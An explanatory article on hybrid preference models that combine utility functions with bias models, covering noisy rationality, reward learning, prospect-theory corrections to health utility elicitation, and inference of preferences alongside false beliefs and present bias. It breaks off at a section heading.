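# Hybrid models of preference: combining rational choice with behavioural corrections when learning what people want

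## Rational choice, its documented failures, and models that combine the two

A hybrid preference model explains a person's choices using both a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and an explicit account of how those choices depart from maximising that score. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists build such models to infer what people want from what they do, since the two do not always match. The utility function comes from rational choice theory. The account of departures comes mostly from psychology and may describe loss aversion, impatience, false belief, limited attention or a rule of thumb.

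Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program that recorded this person's behaviour could predict the next day's smoking almost perfectly. If its designers treated that prediction as a preference and had the program assist with it, the program would help the person smoke. Evans et al. point out that a model can predict behaviour well without having identified what the person values.

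Whether the smoker's choice and preference differ depends on what "preference" means. Under revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, a preference simply represents a choice or a disposition to choose, so the smoker prefers smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which explains choices but is not identical to them. Hybrid models need this second meaning because they assume that a latent utility, an unobserved scoring of outcomes, underlies people's choices, and they use a bias model to describe how the choices depart from it.

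### What a utility function represents

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. Their theorem applies to lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities, and it relies on four axioms.

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
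- Transitivity: a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, the same holds after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of a third thing.

All four axioms are disputed. The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump", in which someone with circular preferences trades around the circle, pays a little at one step, and ends up with the original item and less money. People accept a tiny chance of being killed when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which suggests that continuity can hold even when one outcome is death, though it sounds wrong in such cases. Completeness looks weakest when the options are very different. For example, it isn't obvious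 that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses holidays to show how to measure such a function. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and of Amsterdam at 0. We then offer the person a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when that chance is three in four, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, so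 a scale from 1 to 5, on which Bangkok would get 4, would represent the same preferences.

The spacing between the numbers matters, though, as an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Two utility functions therefore represent the same preferences over lotteries only when one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. For the same reason, one person's utility of 0.75 cannot be compared with another person's 0.75 from the numbers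 alone.

The theorem establishes that a person who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, whether or not they calculate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes this claim from a stronger one, that people really have degrees of belief and desires that determine their choices. A hybrid model is closer to the stronger claim, because if utility merely summarised a person's choices, no distortion could make those choices depart from it.

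### Choice with random error

Even a person with settled preferences slips now and then. The standard way to allow for this is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often and make only random errors. Researchers in machine learning also call it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power β times the option's expected utility. For two options the rule reduces to

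P(A over B) = logistic(β(u(A) − u(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably choices follow utility. In the holiday example with β = 4, Cardiff's utility is 0.25 higher than Bangkok's, so the product of β and the utility difference is 1, and the person picks Cardiff about 73% of the time. Bangkok's utility is 0.75 higher than Amsterdam's, so the product is 3, and the person picks Bangkok about 95% of the time. Errors therefore happen mostly when the utilities are close. With β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and with β = 40 the person picks Cardiff over Bangkok more than 99.9% of the time. Since only the product enters the formula, doubling β and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Modellers therefore often fix β at 1 and let the scale of the utilities reflect how reliable the choices are.

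The formula is older than its use in AI. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons in which each item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e^(βu), the Bradley–Terry model is the logistic rule above. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same form in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. With any number of options, each one's probability is then its share of the total strength. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the Boltzmann rule as an instance of Luce's axiom, so a noisily rational person who is twice as likely to choose tea as coffee is still twice as likely to do so when juice is added to the menu.

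Random utility models can produce the same choice probabilities from a different assumption. In these models, the person always takes the option with the highest utility, but the utility fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that the models differ in the distribution they assume for the fluctuation. Gumbel noise, which has a lopsided bell shape, produces the logistic rule of Bradley, Terry and Luce. Gaussian noise produces a similar rule that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. We therefore cannot tell from choice data that fit the logistic rule whether people had steady wants and chose erratically, or had changing wants and always chose what they wanted most at the time. In both cases, the noise favours no option over another.

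### Learning a reward from behaviour

Reward learning means inferring a numerical objective for an AI system from human actions, comparisons or corrections. The learner starts with many candidate utility functions, uses a choice rule to compute how probable the observed choices would be under each, and gives more weight to the candidates that make those choices more probable.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. For example, a commuter might drive past a park every morning although a motorway would be faster. For each candidate reward, such as time alone or time plus scenery, the learner works out how a nearly optimal driver would behave and compares that behaviour with the recorded routes. If only time mattered, the commuter would be making the same mistake every morning, so the learner gives more weight to a reward that includes scenery.

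Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from comparisons instead. People read two answers from a language model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the logistic rule, applied to the differences in score, assigns high probability to people's choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In the general form of the method, people compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, but Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the statistical techniques resemble those for comparing other objects, such as foods.

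Both methods assume that human behaviour approximately maximises a sum of rewards over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find a similar assumption in work on recommender systems, where many researchers treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one they find most rewarding. The problem in the smoker example therefore also arises in these systems, on a commercial scale.

### Errors with a direction

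Expected utility theory still has wide support as an account of how people ought to choose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers no longer generally think it adequately describes how people do choose. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known evidence in the early 1950s. In one version of his problem, people make two choices, with payoffs decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing in both cases.

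Many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In a second choice, they prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that u(2,400) exceeds 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), so 0.34 u(2,400) exceeds 0.33 u(2,500). The second implies the opposite. No utility function over the prizes fits both choices, because together they violate independence. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found this pattern in 17 of 29 subjects in 1974. Their sample was small, but other experiments in the 1960s and 1970s confirmed the effect.

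Psychologists and economists have since described many such regularities, and five of them matter most for learning preferences. The first two are part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people make choices involving risk.

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. It presupposes what Collins, in *Prospect theory*, calls reference dependence, which means that people value an outcome relative to a reference point, often what they already have. A coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100 gains $5 on average. Someone who counts each lost dollar twice values it at half of 110 minus half of 200, or −45, and turns it down.

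Probability weighting means that the weight people give an outcome differs from its probability. They tend to give very small chances too much weight. For example, people buy two-dollar lottery tickets with one chance in ten million of winning $5 million, even though such a ticket returns fifty cents on average. Some buy them for the pleasure of hoping, however, which is a different explanation. People also tend to treat an increase in probability that makes an outcome certain as larger than an equal increase elsewhere. This is one explanation of Allais's result, where a single ticket separates a sure thing from a near-sure thing in the first choice and 34 chances from 33 in the second.

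Present bias is an extra pull towards whatever is available now. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, even though the extra wait is one day in both cases. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person abandons the plan and takes the $100. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on future rewards falls steeply at first and then more slowly, reproduces this reversal. It also fits a smoker who sincerely intends to stop tomorrow but puts it off again when tomorrow comes.

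Framing effects arise when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90 of 100 patients survive it, but refuse it when told that 10 of 100 die. A utility function over outcomes cannot explain the different choices, since the outcomes are identical.

In a context effect, the preference between two options depends on what else is available. Suppose a shopper leans towards phone A, which is cheap but has little storage, over phone B, which costs more and has more storage. The shop then adds phone C, which costs more than B and has slightly less storage than B. Hardly anyone buys C, but its presence can move shoppers towards B, which looks better by comparison. This shift contradicts both Luce's axiom and strict maximisation, so no value of β will reproduce it.

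Some philosophers would not count every case of this kind as an inconsistency. John Broome argues that if the surrounding options change how a person perceives an option, a full description of that option should include the change, and if they do not, its desirability should stay the same. Finer descriptions can make many seemingly inconsistent preferences consistent, although a theory that allowed any redescription would rule out very little. It is disputed which departures are mistakes, and anyone who uses a bias model to correct a person's choices takes a side in that dispute.

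### Why more data does not cure a systematic error

Random errors cancel out. Suppose the smoker's latent utility for abstaining on a given occasion is 1 higher than for smoking, β is 1, and noise is the only source of error. The smoker then smokes on about 27% of occasions. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 can infer the correct utility difference from that frequency, and its estimate improves with more observations.

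If a craving raises the pull of a cigarette by 3.2 whenever one is at hand, the net advantage of smoking at the moment of choice is 3.2 − 1 = 2.2, and the smoker smokes on about 90% of occasions. The same learner has no term for craving, so it estimates that smoking has a latent utility 2.2 higher than abstaining, when it is actually 1 lower. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.33 after 100 occasions and about 0.03 after 10,000, so the extra data make the estimate ten times more precise without correcting it. Letting β vary would not help. At any β of zero or above, a noisily rational person who prefers abstaining smokes at most half the time, so the learner would still infer from a 90% smoking rate that the person prefers smoking.

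This is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and how the person really chooses. Testing the model on the same kind of choice would not reveal the mismatch, because the model's 90% forecast matches the observed rate. The mismatch causes problems when the learner's conclusion is used for something else, such as advising the smoker or predicting whether the smoker will sign up for a course on quitting.

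### A latent utility, a bias model, and inference over both

A hybrid model adds the missing term. It has a latent utility u, a bias model with parameters of its own (call them b), and usually some random noise governed by β. Together these assign a probability to any set of choices. Bayes' rule then turns observed choices into a joint estimate of all the unknowns:

P(u, b, β | choices) ∝ P(choices | u, b, β) × P(u, b, β)

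The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each combination was before anyone looked at the data. Evans and colleagues use this form, with the unknowns being the person's utilities and beliefs, whether and how strongly the person discounts the future, and the amount of noise.

Different biases affect different parts of the choice model. Loss aversion alters the value of an outcome, and probability weighting alters the probability that multiplies it. Present bias changes the weight on later outcomes. A false belief changes what the person expects an action to bring about but leaves the utilities unchanged, while limited attention removes some options before the person compares them. In each case, setting the bias parameters to neutral values reduces the hybrid to ordinary noisy rationality. A researcher can therefore test whether the correction improves the fit to a given set of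 data enough to justify the added complexity.

If β stays at 1, the hybrid has two unknowns in the smoker's case, the utility difference and the strength of the craving. The 90% figure fixes only their sum, at 2.2. A strong craving that overrides a wish to abstain fits it as well as a real liking for cigarettes with no craving. Separating the two requires another kind of observation. Suppose the smoker decides each evening whether to leave the cigarettes at home the next day, and chooses to do so 73% of the time. If craving does not affect the evening decision, that decision reflects only latent utility, and 73% corresponds to an advantage of 1 for abstaining. The craving must then be 2.2 + 1 = 3.2.

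The arithmetic is easy once one accepts the "if", but that assumption came from the modeller, and neither percentage supports it. Someone who thinks that people feign discipline in the evening and reveal their real tastes at noon could fit the same two percentages with a different bias model and conclude that the smoker likes smoking. Much of the difficulty with hybrid models is deciding which assumptions of this sort are justified.

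The choice of model also depends on its purpose. A descriptive model describes how people do choose, so the craving term belongs in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a predictive use, in which a theory only has to forecast choices correctly and may be wrong about how people arrive at them. The noise-only model would serve a tobacco company well for planning next month's deliveries. A normative theory concerns how people ought to choose. Anyone who holds that the smoker should follow the latent utility rather than the craving has made a normative claim, which no amount of choice data can establish. Prescriptive work is meant to find advice that would help people choose better, given how they do choose. "Abstain, since you value it more" may be sound as a norm but useless to someone who will feel the craving again at noon, while advice to leave the cigarettes at home takes the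 craving into account.

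## Correcting stated choices under risk with prospect theory

The strength of the smoker's craving was an invented number, but for choices that involve risk, Kahneman and Tversky had published estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting by the early 1990s. Decision analysts, who help doctors, patients and health planners compare treatments, used those estimates to build an early explicit hybrid preference model. They need to know how good each health state is on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), so they ask people to imagine gambles over health and calculate utilities from the answers.

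The calculation usually assumes that people maximise expected utility when they answer. If they did, different ways of asking would produce the same utility, apart from random error. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) lists several studies in which this did not happen, and the version published in 2007 cites a health state whose utility ranged from 0.48 to 0.80.

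Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, separated two tasks for which analysts had used expected utility. They kept it for working out the best decision once the utilities are known, but used prospect theory to infer those utilities from what people say, because that step requires a theory of how people really answer. They proposed the correction for cases in which an analyst cannot address the biases by discussing the answers with the person.

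### The value and weighting functions

The numbers come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, who revised their theory of 1979. Its value function applies to gains and losses x, measured from a reference point:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The exponent α makes each extra dollar count for a little less than the one before, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. The median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, so a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129.

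A second function turns probabilities into decision weights:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ separately for gains and losses, with medians of 0.61 and 0.69 respectively. The resulting functions are written w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses. With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13 and a 90% chance gets about 0.71, so people underweight large chances.

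The 1992 theory is called cumulative prospect theory because it applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome (or at least as badly, for losses). The 1979 version weighted each outcome's probability separately, which let it predict that people would choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. The 1992 theory avoids that prediction. When a gamble has one possible gain and one possible loss, the weights are w⁺(p) and w⁻(1 − p), which need not add up to 1.

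These medians come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions. Each student received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and put more weight on the general pattern of the choices than on the parameters.

### A standard gamble worked through

The standard gamble, also called the probability equivalence method, works like the holiday example, with full health and death in place of Cardiff and Amsterdam. Suppose a patient with chronic pain is indifferent between living with the pain for certain and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of full health and a 0.1 chance of death.

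Under expected utility, the utility u of this health state is then 0.90.

Under prospect theory, the answer depends on the reference point. Suppose the patient treats the health state as what they already have. Full health is then a gain of 1 − u, death is a loss of u, and staying put is neither. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues treat differences in utility as the gains and losses, without a further exponent. The patient is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

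w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λ w⁻(1 − p) u

Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ w⁻(1 − p))

With the 1992 medians, w⁺(0.9) is 0.712 and w⁻(0.1) is 0.170. Multiplying 0.170 by the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 gives 0.383, so the corrected utility is 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.383), or 0.65. The patient demanded a 90% chance of a cure partly because they gave extra weight to death as a loss and partly because they overweighted the 10% risk. The two distortions contribute about equally, since correcting for loss aversion alone would give a utility of 0.80 and correcting for probability weighting alone would give 0.81.

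The difference can change the advice. Suppose an operation cures the pain with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise kills the patient, so its expected utility is 0.75. An analyst who took the patient's answer at face value would value living with the pain at 0.90 and advise against the operation. The full correction lowers that value below 0.75, so an analyst who applied it would recommend the operation.

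### Whether the correction makes the answers agree

Researchers cannot observe a patient's true utility for chronic pain, so they test the correction by checking whether different questions yield the same corrected utility. The 2001 experiment compared probability equivalence with certainty equivalence, in which the gamble stays fixed and people name the sure outcome they find equally good. Earlier research had found that probability equivalence gives systematically higher utilities. The analysis covered 48 people, who each answered five questions of each kind. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker removed the discrepancies between the two methods by using the 1992 medians, without any fitting to the new data.

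That is a good result, given that the numbers came from 25 American students. However, agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because two corrected answers can agree and both be wrong. Two methods are also easier to reconcile than five.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues tested five methods of eliciting preferences on 65 economics students at the University of Murcia in Spain. The students attended five sessions at least a week apart, with a different method in each. They considered two unpleasant health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. In three of the methods, they compared a sure outcome with a gamble. In the other two, called "lottery" methods, they compared one gamble with another.

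The table shows the results of both calculations for the students' median answers about the milder state over 38 years. Both calculations assume that each year of life counts equally. The corrected figures use the researchers' reference points, which are the health state itself for probability and value equivalence, and death for the rest.

| Method | What the student adjusts | Utility under expected utility | Utility corrected with the 1992 medians |
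|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence | Chance of full health, against illness for certain | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Certainty equivalence | Years of illness for certain, against a gamble on full health | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Value equivalence | Years of full health in the gamble, against illness for certain | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Probability lottery equivalence | Chance of full health, against a 35% chance of illness | 0.49 | 0.70 |
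| Value lottery equivalence | Years of full health at a 35% chance, against a 35% chance of illness | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Before the correction, the utilities run from 0.47 to 0.87. Afterwards four of them lie between 0.44 and 0.53, but the one from probability lottery equivalence moves away from the others. The students said that a 17% chance of full health was as good as a 35% chance of the illness. The 1992 formula raises 17% to a weight of 0.24 and leaves 35% almost unchanged, so the ratio between them, which is the illness's utility, rises from 0.49 to 0.70. The researchers infer that their students overweighted small probabilities less than the 1992 parameters imply.

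They also tested each pair of methods for a significant difference, making ten comparisons for each combination of health state and duration. Of the 60 comparisons, 44 differed significantly under expected utility, 33 with the borrowed parameters, and 15 when the researchers fitted prospect theory to the students' own answers.

The fitted result is less impressive than it looks because prospect theory had four parameters, which the researchers chose to bring the five utilities together. A rival model with only two parameters, in which people value outcomes differently when one option is certain, left 27 differences. A model with probability weighting but no loss aversion left 40, which suggests that weighting alone cannot explain the disagreement.

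None of the models explained all the results. In value equivalence, for example, students mostly asked for more years of full health than any model predicted. The researchers suspect the cause is scale compatibility, a tendency to pay more attention to the quantity one has to adjust. They left it out of their models because its direction is ambiguous. A person who adjusts a probability might focus on the chance of a cure or on the chance of death.

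### Borrowed parameters and a guessed reference point

The correction assumes that every patient has the median student's biases. If a patient who weighs losses and probabilities evenly values a health state at 0.9, that answer is already correct, and the formula introduces an error of 0.25. Even among the 25 students in the 1992 study, three did not follow the typical pattern of taking risks with some gambles and avoiding them with others. Individual answers were also noisy. When the students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between their two valuations averaged only 0.55.

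Group averages also vary between studies. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues report median fitted parameters for each of their six combinations of state and duration. Applied to the patient's answer of 0.9, these parameters give utilities between 0.74 and 0.88, all well above 0.65. The loss-aversion coefficient is also in dispute, since many estimates lie near 2 but some experiments find no loss aversion. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, tested the suggestion that loss aversion disappears when little is at stake. They measured it separately from probability weighting and from the declining value of each extra dollar, and found that it persisted.

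The reference point matters as much as the parameters, and prospect theory does not specify it. If the patient's reference point is death, every other outcome is a gain, so λ does not apply and the corrected utility is w⁺(0.9), or 0.71. If it is full health, every other outcome is a loss, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels, and the corrected utility is 1 − w⁻(0.1), or 0.83. The operation with a 75% chance of success is therefore worth having if the reference point is death, but not if it is full health.

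The researchers chose the health state because of an earlier suggestion, supported by several experiments, that people take their reference point from the option that stays fixed while they adjust the other. This rule is less clear for certainty equivalence, where the fixed option is a gamble and either full health or death could be the reference point. The researchers chose death there because it fitted the 2001 data better. They had no direct evidence for choices between two gambles, but they suggest that people might use a whole gamble as their reference point.

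### Expected utility as the standard for advice

Even with perfect parameters, the correction would depend on a judgement about which parts of the patient's answer to respect. The patient says they would refuse any operation with less than a 90% chance of success. The corrected advice is to accept one with a 75% chance, on the grounds that the refusal comes from bias.

An analyst could agree that the patient misjudges probabilities and still think that the dread of losing what one has deserves respect. That analyst would correct for probability weighting but not for loss aversion. With u = 0.65 and λ = 2.25, the gamble becomes acceptable only when the chance of success reaches about 81%, so the analyst would advise refusing it. Whether loss aversion is an error is a normative question that has to be argued separately from the formulas. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues keep λ outside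 the utility function so that utility reflects what they call the intrinsic value of a health state, whereas researchers who hold the reference point fixed often include loss aversion in the utility function.

### Questions designed to avoid the distortion

Instead of correcting distorted answers, researchers can ask questions in which the distortion cancels out. The economists Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced the best-known version of this approach, the trade-off method, in 1996.

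Suppose one coin toss pays $1,000 on heads and $200 on tails, and another pays some larger amount on heads but only $100 on tails. The analyst raises the larger amount until the person is indifferent, say at $1,300. Let w be the weight that the person puts on heads, which need not be a half. Indifference means that

w(u(1,300) − u(1,000)) = (1 − w)(u(200) − u(100))

The analyst then repeats the question with $1,300 in place of $1,000, and the person names $1,700. The right-hand side of the equation is the same as before, so the analyst can infer, without knowing w, that the step from $1,300 to $1,700 must add as much utility as the step from $1,000 to $1,300. If u(1,000) is 0 and u(1,700) is 1, then u(1,300) is 0.5. Loss aversion does not affect the answers as long as the person sees all the amounts as gains.

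Once some utilities are known, the analyst can measure the probability weights as well. Suppose the utility of $1,300 is halfway between the utilities of $1,000 and $1,700. If the person is indifferent between $1,300 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,700 with a probability of 0.6 and $1,000 otherwise, the weight given to 0.6 must be 0.5. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function*, used the trade-off method to measure probability weights for gambles over length of life, without assuming a particular formula for the curve. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, extended the method to measure loss aversion as well, again without assuming a formula.

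These methods replace a guess about the average person with measurements of the individual, but they take more questions. Each answer in a trade-off sequence becomes part of the next question, so an early error affects all the later ones. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, point out that answers become less reliable as the number of questions grows. Their statistical method draws a smooth utility curve through a few measured points and shows how uncertain the curve is between them. It works with points from either theory, so it would not remove a bias already in the points.

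Another way to ask fewer questions is to choose each one based on the previous answers. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, do this for all of cumulative prospect theory's functions. Their program starts with a large set of possible value and weighting functions, restricted to the general shapes found in earlier experiments. It then picks a comparison between two gambles whose answer will rule out a large part of the set, discards the functions that conflict with the answer, and repeats. Because the theory multiplies values by weights, the search for a good question is hard to compute. The researchers therefore designed four types of question whose answers give linear constraints.

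Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated answers from a decision maker whose functions they already knew, so the tests cannot show how well it works when people are tired or inconsistent. The procedure also fixes the reference point at zero. Unlike the health researchers, Zhang and colleagues want to calculate how much capital a financial institution should hold against losses, and they base the amount on the most cautious value and weighting functions that remain in the set. They leave the distortions in as part of the preference that the calculation should follow, whereas Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker estimate the distortions so that they can remove them from the advice.

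## Inferring preferences together with false beliefs and impatience

Prospect theory corrects the rational model of single choices between gambles that a researcher has fully described. Someone walking to lunch makes a long series of choices. They may be wrong about which restaurants are open, or give in to temptation at a donut shop they had meant to walk past. Evans and colleagues built a hybrid preference model for such sequences. It estimates what the person wants, what they believe and how impatient they are from the same few actions.

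### A planner that discounts the future

The model starts with a simulated person, or agent, who moves between states, such as positions on a street map. In state s the agent chooses action a by the noisy-rationality rule, applied to an expected utility that counts the action's immediate utility and everything that follows from it:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + the average of EU(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state the action leads to, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The agent must therefore predict its own later choices when it plans, and an impatient agent can predict them incorrectly.

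The model represents impatience as hyperbolic discounting. An outcome at delay d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full utility, and a larger k means steeper discounting. This formula reproduces the reversal between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. If k = 1 per day and each dollar is worth one unit of utility, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2, or 55, so the agent prefers the $100. If both payments are thirty days later, they are worth 100/31, or 3.23, and 110/32, or 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110.

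The plan to wait lasts until the smaller payment is nine days away, when both are worth 10, and after that the person wants the $100. Any k above 0.1 produces a reversal at some point. An agent who discounted payments by a fixed percentage per day of delay would never switch, because one extra day would always reduce their value by the same proportion.

With discounting, the planning equation becomes

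EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Naive and sophisticated agents predict a′ differently. A naive agent uses a delay of d + 1, because it assumes that its future self will discount outcomes as it does today. A sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, because it knows that its future self will not discount a reward that is available immediately. Both types use a delay of 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly. For example, a sophisticated smoker leaves the cigarettes at home, while a naive one takes them along and expects to resist smoking them.

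### The donut store and the vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two types with Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian cafe to donuts. The direct route to the cafe passes a donut store, D2. An identical store, D1, is slightly closer to where they start.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 and the cafe 18, k is 1 per step, and neither woman makes random errors. D1 is 6 steps away, D2 is 7, and the cafe is 9 by the direct route or 11 by a detour that avoids D2. From the start, the cafe by the direct route is worth 18/10, or 1.8, against 1.43 for D1 and 1.25 for D2, so Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe. Six steps later, the donut at D2 is one step away and worth 10/2, or 5, while the cafe is three steps away and worth 18/4, or 4.5, so Alice goes into D2.

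Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees this and rules out reaching the cafe by the direct route. She compares D1, valued at 1.43, with the cafe by the detour, valued at 18/12 = 1.5, and takes the detour.

An observer who assumes the right kind of agent can infer from these paths that Alice and Beth both prefer the cafe, and can put limits on how strong that preference is. If Alice had only wanted donuts, she would have gone to D1, which was closer. With the distances above, she takes her route only if the cafe is worth between about 14.3 and 20. If it were worth less, she would go straight to D1, and if it were worth more, she would resist D2. Beth's detour requires a value between about 17.1 and 20.

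### Inferring everything at once

The observer may also be unsure what the agent knows. Evans and colleagues represent the agent's belief as a probability for each possible state of the world, and the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it sees more. If a noodle shop has closed but the agent is 95% sure it is open, the agent may walk towards the shop until it sees the closed door.

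A candidate explanation of the behaviour therefore has five parts: the utilities U, the initial belief p, the discount rate k, the noise setting β, and the agent's type Y, which can be naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. As in other hybrids, Bayes' rule gives a joint estimate of all five from the observed actions.

The prior treats the parts as independent and spreads probability evenly over a limited range of values for each. For every combination on a grid of these values, the program works out how an agent with that combination would plan and calculates how probable the observed actions would be.

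When the program assumes that Alice knows which restaurants are open, it finds two explanations for her path. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than donuts. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, there is a third explanation for her path, that she was heading for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. This requires her both to believe strongly that the shop is open and to like noodles a lot. If she already knew it was closed, the program can't learn anything from her path about how much she likes noodles.

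More episodes help only to some extent. In one test, the same agent goes to the donut store twice and to the cafe once, taking Beth's detour. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and must treat the cafe trip as noise. The hybrid gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because a sophisticated agent would take a long walk around a donut store to avoid temptation.

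The 0.59 probability supporting this reversal is not much better than even odds, and it depends on the prior. It rises when the modellers assume in advance that very noisy behaviour is less likely. Someone who thought such behaviour more likely would have less reason to discount the two donut trips.

### Comparing the model with human observers

Because Alice has no real preferences to check these conclusions against, Evans and colleagues tested whether people who saw the same paths would explain them in the same way.

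In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's path. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes suggesting that the agent preferred the cafe. They rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth. The other explanations included wanting variety, enjoying a long walk and simply preferring donuts.

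The second experiment removed those clues, so participants had no earlier episodes to go on and did not know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched properties of the model. The participants' top three explanations for each path matched the model's. Both rankings placed false beliefs or ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. For example, one participant thought that Alice had wanted a donut all along and did not know about the closer store. The model ranks time inconsistency lower because it explains the path only within a narrow range of utilities, as in the arithmetic above.

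In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's 59%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. Given the reported margin of 7 points, the result is also consistent with an even split. But a learner that simply counted visits would predict a clear majority for donuts, which the experiment does not support.

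Agreement with observers is a reasonable test in a familiar setting, since people have long practice in working out what others want. But it doesn't prove that the observers are right. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard and more realistic settings as priorities for later work.

### Beliefs that decay with memory

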